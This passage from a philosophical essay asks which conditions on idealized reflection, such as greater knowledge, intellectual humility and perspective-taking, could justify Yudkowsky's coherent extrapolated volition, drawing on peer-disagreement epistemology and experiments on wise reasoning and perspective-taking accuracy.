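Shemmer's own objection is to the step from what the advisor wants to what the advisor recommends. If John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, his wish shows what is good for John. The informed advisor might likewise want leisure for himself and toil for his uninformed counterpart. The theory assumes that he will adjust his wishes to suit his counterpart's circumstances but doesn't specify how.

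The natural remedy, requiring that the advisor be benevolent, is circular, because to be benevolent towards someone is to aim at that person's well-being, which the theory was supposed to define. Shemmer instead lets the advisor recommend only what the person could in principle reasonably accept. It is enough if someone the person has good reason to trust could see the justification. If the informed self has converted to a religion, and the facts permit the conversion without requiring it, he can't simply pass his faith on as advice. Shemmer thinks the resulting theory is coherent but no longer matches what people ordinarily mean by well-being.

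### Why idealize at all

In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) asked what justifies these theories in improving the judge. We have reason to keep a watch working because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a working watch tracks it better. If the watch's reading determined the time, the watch would be right even with a flat battery, and we wouldn't have that reason to replace the battery. Most of the theories above hold that the ideal judge's reactions make things good or right, so they can't appeal to an independent truth to explain why better conditions produce better reactions. Without some other explanation, it looks as if their defenders chose the conditions because people's actual desires gave embarrassing results.

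Sobel's 2009 reply relies on cases such as that of a man who has never tasted pineapple and doesn't want any. He is reacting to a guess about its taste. Information lets him respond to pineapple itself, which is a reason to inform him even if only his own responses make pineapple good for him. Enoch was not persuaded and answered in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

Sobel's reply works best for mistakes about the object of a desire. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith (2021) lists eight cases in which people seem to want the wrong thing, and only one is straightforwardly of this kind. In that case, Alfred wants his puppy to be happy and doesn't know that it is an unconscious robot. In another, Harriet feels a sadistic wish to see a co-worker suffer and wishes she didn't. She isn't mistaken about the co-worker. An idealization that removes her sadism gives one of her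 desires priority over another, and information alone doesn't explain why it should. Carlsmith similarly asks why a person's calm judgments should count for more than her heated ones if there is no independent truth for calm people to see more clearly.

One answer is that she already trusts her judgment more when she is calm. Ben-Moshe defends the impartial spectator in a similar way, arguing that it develops from people's own wish to deserve approval. This gives a reason to accept the condition that doesn't depend on liking its results, but only to people who have that wish.

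### Idealizations that diverge

Even a well-justified procedure may not yield a single answer. In his 1988 critique of Brandt, David Velleman pointed out that the same facts can be presented in many forms. A patient can learn about an operation from survival statistics, a film of the surgery or a former patient's story. All three may be accurate and vivid, yet leave her with different desires. Brandt's definition then fails to pick out a single desire that would survive exposure to the facts. She could take in all three, but the order in which she did so might affect what she ended up wanting.

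Carlsmith develops that worry with a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. The book looks like brainwashing to her now, though she would call it an insight after reading it, so it is unclear whether her idealized self should read it. One test is whether the same method could have persuaded her of anything, in which case its influence is suspect. But the novel might pass this test, because it might work only through its particular content. Attachment to a home town would fail the test, since people become attached to whichever town they happen to have, yet few would count that as brainwashing.

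Asking whether the idealized self would endorse the process that produced it does not help either. The new egoist would gladly endorse having read the novel, and someone brainwashed into valuing only paperclips could endorse the brainwashing. Carlsmith concludes that this kind of self-approval is too easy to obtain to distinguish a good procedure from a bad one. Judging procedures by the person's present preferences about them instead would put those preferences beyond criticism, and they may conflict with one another anyway.

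The usual reply is that different procedures might converge. Carlsmith grants that they might, and that partial agreement would be worth something. For example, few of a person's possible idealized selves would want to fill the universe with helium. CEV also relies on partial agreement, which protects people from an arbitrary answer but leaves the machine little to act on if their wishes diverge widely.

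### Tiberius and the limits of reflection

Nobody can occupy every standpoint at once, which is a problem for the idea of a fully informed advisor. In *Wisdom and Perspective*, the philosopher Valerie Tiberius (2005) starts from this limit and treats it as a permanent feature of human life that a wise person has to manage. She distinguishes practical perspectives, in which a person is absorbed in some value such as her work or her children, from the reflective perspective, in which she steps back and asks whether her values are justified.

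One of Tiberius's examples comes from Railton. Juan flies to see his wife Linda, who is depressed, although giving the fare to Oxfam would do more good. On reflection he can approve of being the kind of husband who does this, but he can't be that husband while checking whether each visit is morally defensible. Tiberius argues that people also learn what friendship or parenthood is worth partly by being absorbed in it. A person who did nothing but reflect would therefore miss some of what she needed to reflect on. An extrapolation that gave Fred a thousand years of uninterrupted thought could leave him worse informed about his own good.

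In Tiberius's account, a wise person shifts between perspectives at the right time and for the right reasons. She can't always use reflection to decide when to shift, because the question is often whether to reflect at all. Gus, for example, loves his dog but has begun to worry about it so much that he gets nothing done at work and turns down invitations he would like to accept. If Gus is wise, it will dawn on him that he has become obsessive, because he is still faintly aware of his other values even while he is preoccupied with the dog. The description is recognizable but would be hard to turn into a rule, and readers must largely judge for themselves which reasons are the right ones.

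Tiberius later expanded the account into a book, *The Reflective Life*. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the book describes how to choose the goods of life but leaves open which goods to choose. It rejects idealizations of the reflecting person and defends four virtues: attentional flexibility, perspective, optimism and self-awareness. Attentional flexibility includes knowing when not to reflect. Perspective means keeping one's attitudes in proportion to what one judges important. The virtues are justified because they help a person hold values that fit together and that her experience confirms. Their authority comes from her desire to live a life that can bear her own scrutiny, which Tiberius calls contingent but not arbitrary. The reviewer complains that Tiberius relies on coherence for nearly everything but never discusses it properly.

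Of the philosophers discussed here, Tiberius comes closest to a set of reflective habits designed for limited people. Her perspectives belong mostly to one person at different moments, whereas psychologists who score wise reasoning often ask about other people's views. She is also describing how to live, which a person can keep revising, while an extrapolation has to produce something a machine can act on.

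### Humility and omniscience

Firth's observer knows every non-ethical fact, so he has nothing to be humble about, and adding intellectual humility to his qualities wouldn't change any of his reactions. Several other habits of wise reasoning are also useless to him. He never needs to defer to an expert or ask how a quarrel looked to the other side, because he already knows what they could tell him. If the future is open, he knows that it is uncertain, just as he knows every other non-ethical fact.

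An ideal observer who knows every ordinary fact might still be unsure about ethics, because he could miss moral truths if they are independent of his reactions. Firth's theory rules this out because the observer's reactions settle what is right. Carlsmith raises a harder case with "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy and all the information there is, who still has to decide how to weigh his conflicting values. Since galaxy Joe's problem isn't ignorance, humility might make him hesitate without giving him a reason to decide either way. Balancing interests is still necessary with full information, because someone who knows exactly what everyone has at stake has to decide how much each stake should count.

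Humility therefore matters only where knowledge remains incomplete. This limits what it could add to an extrapolation, but doesn't make it useless. In Yudkowsky's formula, people know more, but not everything, and even an AI wouldn't know the results of experiments that nobody has run. Partial knowledge can also make humility more necessary, since someone who has learned a great deal about one side of a dispute may become surer than the evidence allows. And if people learn things in sequence, humility could affect how firmly they hold an early conclusion before they meet the arguments against it.

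### Five tests

Each of these disputes shows a way that a condition on reflection can fail. The five tests below check for those failures in the conditions considered from here on. No philosopher named above proposed these tests as a set.

1. The condition should be determinate. People who apply it to the same person should arrive at much the same conclusions, whatever choices of order or presentation they make along the way. Velleman's patient and Carlsmith's novel-reader show how a condition can fail.
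2. It should be non-circular. Nobody should need to know already what is good, or who is wise, in order to apply it. A requirement of benevolence fails if the aim is to define well-being.
3. It should be able to change the outcome. At least some people should reach different conclusions with the condition than without it, given the other conditions already in force. Humility fails when added to omniscience.
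4. It should have a justification independent of its outputs. This is Enoch's demand for a reason to impose the condition other than approval of the conclusions it leads to.
5. It should be checkable. People with ordinary abilities should be able to tell, at least roughly, whether the reflecting person has met it. Nobody could do so for Firth's observer.

A condition can meet each test to a greater or lesser degree, and may do well on one but badly on another as a result. Omniscience has an excellent justification wherever there are mistakes to correct, but nobody can check whether a reasoner has it. None of the tests requires decent conclusions, so a coherent but cruel reasoner could meet a condition that passed all five.

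"Knew more" works well when a person's aim is already fixed. It changes which box Fred asks for, and the justification doesn't depend on liking that result, because he wanted the diamond all along. It involves no circularity, and anyone can check whether he knows the location. The condition works less well when new knowledge changes what a person wants for its own sake, as the egoist novel does. She then has no settled aim that the knowledge could help her achieve, and the order in which she learns things may determine what she ends up wanting. The designers could limit the information to what is relevant, but deciding what is relevant may already require a view about what matters. If the condition covers everything an AI knows, no human could check that it had been met. So the phrase passes all five tests for Fred and the diamond, but for larger questions it clearly passes only the third.

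"Thought faster" is determinate if it means only speed. The same reasoning run twice as fast reaches the same answer in half the time, so the extra speed changes the outcome only when there is a deadline. In Yudkowsky's fuller sense, which includes greater mental capacity, the phrase can change the outcome, as in his banana example. It is also non-circular, and well justified for problems like the banana, where a better solution is recognizably better. But designers could expand a mind in many ways and let it run for any length of time, so in this sense the phrase is not determinate. The justification is also weaker when a person's motives distort their reasoning. Fred, who plans to kill Steve out of hatred, might use the extra capacity to construct better excuses. An observer would need some standard beyond the length of time Fred had spent thinking to judge whether he had thought well.

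## Intellectual humility and whether humble reflectors would agree

Intellectual humility seems to be part of the missing standard, since a humble Fred would at least suspect his own excuses. It could also greatly affect a procedure that acts only where people's wishes agree. Humble people might lose the convictions that a firm agreement needs, or they might listen to one another until they agree. Which is more likely depends partly on what humility is, and philosophers and psychologists have used the word to mean several different things.

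### Three readings of humility

In *Intellectual Humility*, Whitcomb, Battaly and colleagues (2015) borrow the example of Mary, a well-read woman. When someone mentions a book in a tone that assumes she knows it, she says she doesn't, where many people would nod as if they did. Most people would call Mary humble, but there are at least three accounts of what makes her so.

Intellectual humility can mean low confidence. The dictionary definition that Whitcomb and colleagues quote is "having a lowly opinion of oneself", and some philosophers have held that a humble person underrates her own merits despite the evidence. Someone who is humble in this sense about her opinions holds all of them less firmly than the evidence warrants.

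Another is calibrated confidence, which matches each belief to the evidence and so allows a humble person to be very sure of some things.

Whitcomb and colleagues defend a third account, on which humility is "proper attentiveness to, and owning of, one's intellectual limitations". Owning a limitation means believing that one has it, admitting it when appropriate, caring about it, and feeling regret about it rather than hostility towards whoever points it out. In their example, a department chair newly promoted to associate dean knows that he is terrible at budgets but doesn't own this limitation, because he overspends drastically and blames the recession.

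The three accounts of humility have different implications when a person is right and knows it. Suppose Fred's friend watched someone put the diamond in box B, and Fred still insists on box A. If humility is low confidence, the friend should become less sure of what he saw. This makes him a worse adviser, because he may end up handing over the empty box. The other two accounts avoid this problem. If humility is calibration, he should stay almost certain, because people rarely misremember something they saw a minute ago. If it is owning limitations, he can also stay almost certain, while admitting that his eyesight is poor and agreeing to look again if someone may have switched the boxes.

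Calibration and owning one's limitations lead to the same advice here, but a person can have either without the other. Whitcomb and colleagues describe a man who isn't humble even though he correctly judges that his beliefs about current affairs are unjustified. He keeps making pronouncements and turns hostile when anyone questions him. They also describe a woman who handles her limitations well but underrates her strengths because her family belittled them throughout her childhood. In their view, she is humble but lacks proper pride. So a person could meet their definition of humility and still give up too easily when she is right.

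*The Puzzle of Humility and Disparity* (Whitcomb, Battaly and colleagues 2021) presents the puzzle that humility seems uncalled for in people who are oppressed. One of its examples is Frederick Douglass, who had been enslaved and wrote of perceiving his own human nature. If humility meant low confidence, Douglass would have had to doubt that slavery wronged him. Calibration would not require that doubt, but moral judgments have no answer key, so a defender of slavery could also claim to be calibrated. Owning limitations doesn't need an answer key, and Douglass could admit gaps in his schooling without doubting that he was a human being with a right to liberty. But the definition requires "proper" attentiveness to limitations, and people who disagree about slavery may also disagree about whose limitations deserve attention, so the condition is partly circular.

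It is also unclear how much a definition of intellectual humility should include. A review for the John Templeton Foundation (2020) warns that if researchers build associated motives, emotions and behaviour into the definition, their measures will pick up something other than humility. The warning seems to apply to the limitations-owning account, on which owning a limitation includes caring about it and regretting it. Haggard, Rowatt and colleagues (2018) nevertheless developed a questionnaire for this account in *Finding middle ground between intellectual arrogance and intellectual servility*. Baehr (2022), in *Limitations-Owning and the Interpersonal Dimensions of Intellectual Humility*, considers whether respect and generosity in conversation belong to humility, and argues that some of these qualities express other virtues. If he is right, a group of humble people might still argue badly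 because they lack those other virtues.

Wisdom researchers define intellectual humility in terms such as awareness of what one does and does not know. These definitions fit calibration or owning one's limitations much better than they fit low confidence. The argument that humility would obstruct coherent extrapolated volition depends on confusing humility with low confidence.

### The case that humility obstructs coherence

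Yudkowsky wrote that coherence, the agreement on which the machine would act, increases as more people actively agree, and also as individuals support their wishes with "stronger emotions or more settled philosophy". The argument against humility starts from the second part of that rule:

1. Coherence grows with the strength and settledness of people's wishes.
2. Humility makes wishes weaker and less settled.
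3. So if people reflect humbly, their wishes will be less coherent, and the machine will have less to act on.

The first premise is faithful to the 2004 paper, although Yudkowsky soon had doubts about such rules. He gave no formula, but a made-up score can illustrate what the argument would mean in practice. A group's score is its share of humanity multiplied by the average strength of its wish, from 0 to 1. The score can be applied to his own example of a slight preference in 60 per cent of humanity against a strong one in 10 per cent.

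| | Majority (60 per cent) | Minority (10 per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Before humility | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 |
| Humility halves the minority's strength | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045 |
| Humility halves both | 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 | 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045 |

The minority outweighs the majority at first. If humility weakens only the minority's wish, the majority outweighs the minority. If humility weakens both wishes equally, the minority stays ahead, but both scores are low. If the machine acts only on scores above 0.05, it could have acted on either wish before but can now act on neither.

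It matters who the 10 per cent are. If they are zealots who have never heard a good objection, humility ought to weaken their wish. But they might instead be enslaved people who want to be free. Low confidence would halve the strength of both groups' wishes. Calibration would in principle weaken only the zealots' wish, though someone would have to judge which group had better grounds.

The second premise is true almost by definition if humility means low confidence, but it is doubtful on the other two readings. Calibration lowers the confidence of people who were too sure, but it also raises the confidence of people who were too timid. Owning limitations can make a conviction more settled, because a person who has taken objections seriously and still holds her view has less reason to expect that the next objection will change her mind. Whitcomb and colleagues predict that humble people will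 be readier to revise a cherished belief when they learn of reasons against it, but they present this as plausible, not as a finding.

The premise also confuses confidence in a belief with the strength of a wish. A father whose daughter is ill may be very unsure which of two drugs will help her and still desperately want her to recover. Humility about medicine weakens his wish for a particular drug, but not his more important wish for her recovery. If the machine can identify the drug that works, his uncertainty does him no harm.

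Even where humility weakens wishes, it could raise or lower coherence, since Yudkowsky wanted coherence to be easier to counter than to create. Some of the people who most stubbornly block agreement are surer than they should be, and humility might weaken their wishes more than others'. Suppose, again for illustration, that opposition counts double. A wish held by 60 per cent at strength 0.5 scores 0.30, and opposition from 10 per cent at strength 0.9 takes away 0.18, which leaves 0.12. If humility halves only the opponents' strength, the result rises to 0.21.

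Humility would reduce coherence if it meant low confidence, or if the wishes it weakened were mostly the ones people shared. That loss would be welcome where the shared confidence was unwarranted, because a machine that reshapes the world based on people's agreement should not rely on agreement that comes from everyone's overconfidence.

### The case that humility produces agreement

The opposite argument comes from philosophers who study peer disagreement. Epistemic peers have the same evidence on a question and are about equally good at judging it. In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen 2007), two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 each and the other gets $45. They have done this many times, and when they disagreed, each was right equally often. Neither is tired or has drunk more wine than the other. Christensen thinks each friend should now give the two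 answers roughly equal credence.

Christensen doesn't think that people who weigh evidence differently can always agree to differ. In one example, two doctors have studied the same patient and the same literature. One gives theory A a 65 per cent chance of being true and the other gives it 35 per cent, because one cares more about simplicity and the other about fit with the data. Theory A calls for an excruciating treatment. Christensen argues that the first doctor can't say that her colleague's opinion is just as well supported as her own and then order the treatment anyway. She should either conclude that her colleague has weighed the evidence badly or move towards his opinion.

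Kelly (2010), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, calls the general position the Equal Weight View and illustrates it before arguing against it. On this view, if an agnostic gives the existence of God a probability of 0.5, an atheist gives it 0.1, and they regard each other as peers, both should move to 0.3. Adam Elga defends the view with an argument about a long series of horse races. Suppose you and an equally good judge often disagree about which horse won, and each time you stay 70 per cent sure that you were right. After enough races, you would have to conclude that you are much the better judge without having learned any of the results, which Elga calls absurd.

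If humble people follow this advice repeatedly, they converge. The statistician Morris DeGroot described the process in 1974. In his model, each person replaces their opinion with a weighted average of everyone's, then does it again with the new opinions. Suppose Ada gives some claim a probability of 0.9 and Ben gives it 0.3. Ada puts a weight of 0.8 on her own opinion and 0.2 on Ben's. Ben is humbler, and puts 0.6 on his own and 0.4 on Ada's. After one round:

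- Ada's opinion is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78.
- Ben's opinion is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54.

The gap has shrunk from 0.60 to 0.24. After another round they are at about 0.73 and 0.64, and they eventually converge on 0.70. In this model, agreement takes surprisingly little humility, because with two people any fixed positive weight on the other's opinion is enough.

Ada and Ben meet at 0.70 rather than halfway, at 0.60, because Ada moved less. The model doesn't represent who was right. If Ben had the better grounds, his humility left both of them further from the truth than equal deference would have. An extrapolation that used this kind of averaging would therefore favour the stubborn unless it made everyone equally humble.

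Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause studied a variant in 2002 in which people listen only to those whose opinions are already close to their own. Suppose four people start at 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, and each averages the opinions within 0.25 of their own. After one round the first two are at 0.2, the other two are at 0.8, and nobody moves again. If each had listened to everyone within 0.8, all four would have reached 0.5 in one round. Humility only towards people with similar opinions thus produces agreement within two camps, but not coherence across the group.

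### Holding firm

Kelly rejects the Equal Weight View because it takes into account what people believe but not whether they had good reason to believe it. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.2, but two people misjudge it and arrive at 0.9 and 0.7. If they split the difference and settle on 0.8, they have done all that the view requires. Kelly objects that this turns irrational beliefs into reasonable ones. The view also treats a person who judged the evidence correctly the same as one who didn't. On his alternative, the Total Evidence View, the right response depends on all the evidence, including the original evidence and the fact that a peer disagrees.

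Kelly's earlier position was firmer. In *The epistemic significance of disagreement*, he admitted to finding it unsettling that many people he respected disagreed with him about disagreement, but denied that this gave him a good reason to doubt his thesis. In 2010 he still held that two people who disagree can sometimes both reasonably keep their opinions. In his example, two people have the same evidence, but one has 0.7 confidence in a hypothesis and the other slightly less. Each thinks the other's confidence is reasonable, so it is hard to see why either has to change. A defender of equal weight can reply that any body of evidence supports exactly one degree of confidence, so at least one of them has made a mistake. That is a strong claim about evidence, and it would be even stronger about wishes, because two people who agree on every fact could surely differ a little in how much they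 value solitude without either being unreasonable.

Critics also accuse the Equal Weight View of making people spineless. Well-informed, intelligent people disagree widely on almost any difficult moral or political question, so anyone who regarded them all as peers would have to suspend judgment on nearly all such questions. Christensen quotes Peter van Inwagen's observation that he knew of no philosopher who declined to take sides.

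Elga answers that people seldom have to count their opponents as peers. Ann and Beth disagree about abortion. They have also disagreed about whether human beings have souls and about when doctors may let a dying infant die, and in Ann's opinion Beth was wrong about most of it. Ann therefore has no reason to think Beth equally likely to be right about abortion, and she may keep her view. *Disagreement* (2012) also contends that acknowledged peers are hard to find. In *Unconfirmed Peers and Spinelessness*, Sherman (2015) argues that people who can't tell whether their opponents are peers can sometimes remain confident if they find justifiable reasons to think those opponents less credible.

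These replies save the Equal Weight View from spinelessness, but they give up most of the convergence. If people owe equal weight mainly to those who already share their outlook, they are much like the four people who listened only to their neighbours. Ann and Beth would each move closer to their own political friends, but the deep disputes, where a procedure such as CEV most needs help, would remain.

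Defenders of the equal weight view have had trouble converging too. Asked about this in an interview with 3:16 AM, Christensen said that he was much less confident in his position than he would be if all the excellent epistemologists endorsed it, but suspected that he was still a bit more confident than his position allowed. *More hope for conciliationism*, a later defence, concedes that it is still unsettled whether evidence about one's own reliability should affect one's beliefs about the original question at all. These philosophers have read one another's arguments carefully for two decades, so they are a fair, though very small, test of how far shared reasons can bring people to agree.

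### Meeting in the middle and sharing reasons

Two people can reach the same opinion in different ways. The friends in the restaurant could each move to 50 per cent confidence and stop there, or they could redo the sum on paper and find that one of them forgot to carry a 1. Only redoing the sum gives them a reason to agree beyond each other's word. Weatherson objects that the equal weight view would require him to move towards a friend's conclusion even after he has examined the friend's reasons and found them inadequate. By then, he has already taken account of whatever was persuasive in them.

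The distinction limits what humility could contribute to an extrapolation. People who knew more and had considered all the arguments would already have shared their reasons. Equal weight would then only require those who still disagreed to move towards each other because they disagreed. On a factual question, the machine would seldom need that step because it could use the evidence directly, as Fred's friend can open the boxes without asking what others think. On a question of value, the step loses its justification. The friends in the restaurant should compromise because each has been right equally often, and Kelly notes that such track records are much easier to find for weather forecasts than for metaphysics. People who disagree about values would not accept the same track record of wanting the right things. If there is no fact about which wish is correct, as Yudkowsky seems to allow for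 at least some questions, it is unclear what two people would be peers at.

Averaging also makes the result depend on timing. *Disagreement, equal weight and commutativity* (2009) identifies the problem in Elga's version of the view, and simple averaging shows how it arises. Suppose the agnostic and the atheist average their credences to 0.3 and then find evidence that is nine times as likely if God exists. By the ordinary rules of probability, both go to about 0.79. If they find the evidence first, the agnostic goes to 0.9 and the atheist to 0.5, and they then average to 0.7. The evidence and the conversation are the same in both cases. A condition that required equal weight would do badly on the test of determinacy unless the designers also fixed when people average their credences.

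A more modest claim survives, which is that humble people may be more likely to hear a reason in the first place. Whitcomb and colleagues predict that people who own their limitations will listen to opposing views and spend longer trying to understand those who hold them. That could matter in an extrapolation where people learn and argue in sequence, because an early refusal to listen might lead someone to views that no later argument would change. Whether they would then agree depends on whether the reasons favour one side.

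### Wise reasoning and polarization

Brienza, Kung and Chao (2021), in *Wise reasoning, intergroup positivity, and attitude polarization across contexts*, tested whether people who reason wisely about a conflict are less hostile to the other side. They used the SWIS, which measures the whole cluster of wise reasoning habits, so the results can't isolate the effect of humility.

They began with five correlational studies of real conflicts in 2014 and 2015. These included the Umbrella Movement in Hong Kong, the protests after a Black man died in police custody in Baltimore, and the dispute over same-sex marriage in the United States. Participants belonged to or identified with one of the groups involved. They read about the conflict, reported how they had reasoned about it, and rated one or both groups for warmth, trust or general favourability. Across the four studies that compared distinct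 groups, wiser reasoning correlated with more positive feelings towards the other side at 0.21, equivalent to about 4 per cent of the variation in those feelings.

Polarization, the gap between how people rated their own side and the other, was also smaller among stronger wise reasoners, at 0.67 standard deviations compared with 1.24 among weaker ones. The smaller figure was not statistically significant, but its confidence interval ran from almost no gap to a gap of 1.42, so we can't conclude that polarization had disappeared. Among liberal and LGBTQ participants in the American marriage study, even the stronger reasoners favoured their own side by a wide margin.

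Two experiments then tested for a causal effect. In the first, Brienza and colleagues assigned 776 white citizens of Britain and the United States to either a short exercise or no exercise, then measured their feelings about immigrants. Those who did the exercise thought about a news article from an outside perspective and answered questions about other viewpoints, possible changes, uncertainties, and how everyone could work together towards an arrangement that made all parties happy. The exercise raised their wise reasoning scores from 3.18 to 3.52 on a five-point scale. It also reduced polarization slightly, explaining about 1 per cent of the variation, but neither the rise in warmth towards immigrants nor the fall in warmth towards fellow citizens was significant on its own.

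The second experiment, run in the United States during the COVID-19 pandemic, had a better design. The researchers registered their predictions in advance. A comparison group also wrote about the article, but gave their own stance and three reasons for it, so that any difference would not come merely from thinking harder. Among 791 white participants, the main effect on polarization was not significant (p = 0.165, or 0.083 on the one-sided test the researchers had planned). Ratings of Chinese citizens and Asian Americans were higher after the exercise, at 66.5 compared with 62.9 in the comparison groups. The exercise also weakened the link between conservatism and polarization, but this effect was again small.

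In an exploratory analysis of what people wrote, participants who did the exercise used more tentative words, such as "maybe" and "perhaps", but this did not account for the reduction in polarization. Instead, the exercise was statistically linked to lower polarization through longer words and fewer uses of "they" and "them". This suggests that people became less hostile because they stopped treating the other side as a single alien group, not because they became less sure of themselves. Brienza and colleagues also interpret the attitudes of wiser reasoners as balanced rather than weak or indifferent, which is some evidence against the premise that humility weakens people's wishes.

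But people can feel warmer towards a group without agreeing with it. A Christian may come to like her gay neighbours and still oppose same-sex marriage, and a procedure for identifying coherent wishes would then show the two sides as far apart as before. The immigration experiment came closest to measuring agreement, because participants said how far they supported policies such as barring immigrants from schools and hospitals. The exercise had no robust direct effect on their answers. A mediation analysis showed only an indirect effect, in which reduced polarization was linked to lower support for such policies. This is weak evidence that the exercise changed what anyone wanted.

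## Considering other perspectives and recognizing uncertainty and change

Someone doing the exercise that Brienza and colleagues gave their participants could write thoughtfully about how immigrants see a new policy and still be wrong about what immigrants think. Psychologists' definitions of perspective-taking leave it unclear whether that person has considered another perspective or only tried to. A designer who made perspective-taking a condition on reflection would have to decide whether a mistaken attempt counts.

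### What it means to consider a perspective

Considering a perspective means asking how a situation looks from someone else's position and treating the answer as relevant to one's own thinking. Suppose Nora wants to sell the farm that she and her brother Tom inherited. She considers his perspective when she asks what the sale would mean to him. She simulates it accurately if she correctly concludes that he is afraid of losing his neighbours. She sympathizes if his fear moves her. She gives his perspective weight if it counts in her decision, for instance if she offers him the farmhouse before looking for a buyer.

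Understanding someone's perspective accurately, sympathizing with them, and giving weight to their wishes don't always occur together. A swindler needs to understand Tom's fears accurately but doesn't need to sympathize with them. Nora might feel sorry for Tom about their parents' orchard when he never cared about it. She might also give weight to his wishes because he owns half the farm, without asking why he has them. Johnson and colleagues distinguish perspective seeking from viewpoint balancing, but neither definition mentions accuracy or sympathy.

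There are also two ways to simulate a perspective. Nora can imagine herself in Tom's place, with her own tastes and her job in the city, or she can imagine being Tom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* attributes a similar distinction to David Velleman, who contrasted imagining what Napoleon saw at Austerlitz with imagining being Napoleon as he saw it. Imagining being someone else would require removing every trace of oneself from the scene, which is probably impossible. A realistic condition would therefore have to allow some of Nora's own perspective to remain when she imagines Tom's.

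### Whose perspectives count

CEV extrapolates the wishes of humankind. Requiring people to consider perspectives raises the separate question of whom each person must think about while reflecting. A designer could require Nora to think about her cattle without giving the cattle any say in the result.

Some perspectives are hard to consider, such as those of the dead. Nora's parents may have wanted the farm to stay in the family, and the philosopher David Boonin argues that dead people's preferences still matter, though few others agree. Future people have no views yet, and Nora's choices may help determine which views they form. Animals have experiences that humans, with their different senses, may be unable to imagine. Even among humans, a sighted person who walks around a room blindfolded gets a poor idea of lifelong blindness.

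The wickedness of a fanatic's views is no reason to leave out his perspective, because considering it doesn't mean giving it weight, and understanding him may help others anticipate what he will do. But people lose the ability to adopt one another's perspectives when their ideologies are too far apart, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, so the condition would be hardest to meet in the conflicts where it is most needed.

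The designer would also have to say how many perspectives are enough. If Nora consults twenty landowners and one tenant, she has considered many perspectives but learned little about tenants. A rule could require one perspective from every affected group, but then someone has to decide how to divide people into groups.

Finally, someone has to check whether Nora's beliefs about others are accurate. Tom can correct her beliefs about him, and historians might correct her beliefs about the dead, but future people and animals can't correct her. In an extrapolation, the machine could compare a simulated Nora's beliefs about Tom with its own model of him. But if that model were accurate enough for this check, the machine could just tell her what Tom thinks, which the "knew more" condition seems to require anyway.

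### Experiments on perspective-taking and accuracy

Most people expect perspective-taking to improve accuracy. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) described several tests of understanding other people to 336 online workers and asked whether people would do better if they just took the test or if they tried to take the other person's perspective. About 68 per cent chose the perspective-takers. The researchers had expected the same, and they ran 25 experiments partly because they kept looking for a test on which perspective-taking would help.

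The first fifteen experiments used standard tests with strangers. Participants named the emotion in photographs of faces, eyes or postures, judged whether smiles were genuine, or judged whether people on video were lying. One group received no special instructions, while another read instructions to adopt the perspective of the person in the picture as if they were that person. The second group reported trying harder to take the other person's perspective and took longer to answer, but they were less accurate overall, by 0.26 standard deviations. Few of the individual comparisons were significant, and the perspective-takers did better in one of the experiments on smiles.

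Photographs of strangers give a perspective-taker little information, so nine further experiments used romantic partners, or strangers who had just had a short conversation. Participants predicted how the other person would rate activities, films, jokes, works of art or statements of opinion, or what the other person thought after a simulated performance review. Perspective-takers' predictions were again slightly further from the true answers, by 0.16 standard deviations, although two other ways of scoring accuracy showed no significant difference. Across all 25 experiments, perspective-taking lowered accuracy by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.32). On the test with 24 faces, that is a loss of roughly half a correct answer.

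Perspective-taking did make people less egocentric. In one task, Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and leaves, and her sister moves it to a red one. Participants who took Vicki's perspective were less likely to expect her to look in the red container, where they knew the violin was. Eyal and colleagues point out that being less egocentric makes people more accurate about someone else only if that person differs from them. Spouses often hold similar opinions, and in an earlier study they would have predicted each other's opinions better by assuming they agreed on everything.

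The final experiment compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking the partner about it. In each of 104 couples, one person predicted the other's answers to 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. Some predictors used whatever strategy they liked, some spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were the partner, and others spent five minutes asking their partner about half or all of the statements. The partners answered in words, so the predictors still had to translate the answers into numbers.

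| Strategy | Average error in points | Exactly right, out of 20 | Confidence, from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any strategy | 1.46 | 4.90 | 7.30 |
| Imagining the partner's day | 1.71 | 3.95 | 7.05 |
| Asking about half the statements | 1.15 and 1.21 (two groups) | 7.43 and 6.35 | 7.00 and 6.65 |
| Asking about every statement | 0.88 | 8.60 | 7.55 |

Those who asked about half the statements improved only on the half they had discussed. People who had heard the answers were not significantly more confident than people who had guessed. On average, participants thought they had got nearly 14 statements exactly right, but they had got about 6.

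The comparison groups in these experiments were also trying to work out what someone thought or felt, so the experiments tested the instruction to imagine being that person, not whether thinking about others is better than ignoring them. The tasks also involved faces and tastes more than moral disputes. When people disagree deeply, becoming less egocentric should correct a real error, but taking an opponent's perspective has other dangers. In some competitive negotiations, people who did so overestimated how selfish the other side would be, and Epley warns in *Be Mindwise* that it can drive the two sides further apart.

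So a condition that required only imagination would be a poor one. Nora could meet it with five minutes of sincere effort, end up understanding Tom less accurately, and have no way of noticing. *Perspective Mistaking* recommends "perspective getting", which means obtaining information from the other person, usually by asking. *Through a looking glass darkly*, a review of research on how people infer other people's thoughts, also concludes that this is the most widely effective method. It would suit CEV, because people who "had grown up farther together" would have had many such conversations. But conversation may also change people's opinions. In the final experiment of *Perspective Mistaking*, couples who had discussed every statement held more similar opinions than couples who had not, possibly because the predictors had moved towards their partners' views.

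Imagination might still be worth requiring because it can draw a person's attention to what she already knows. Eyal and colleagues allow that it could prompt a politician to use knowledge about voters that she would otherwise have overlooked. Similarly, a person who knew everything about Tom could forget to think about him, and requiring her to imagine his perspective would bring him to mind.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

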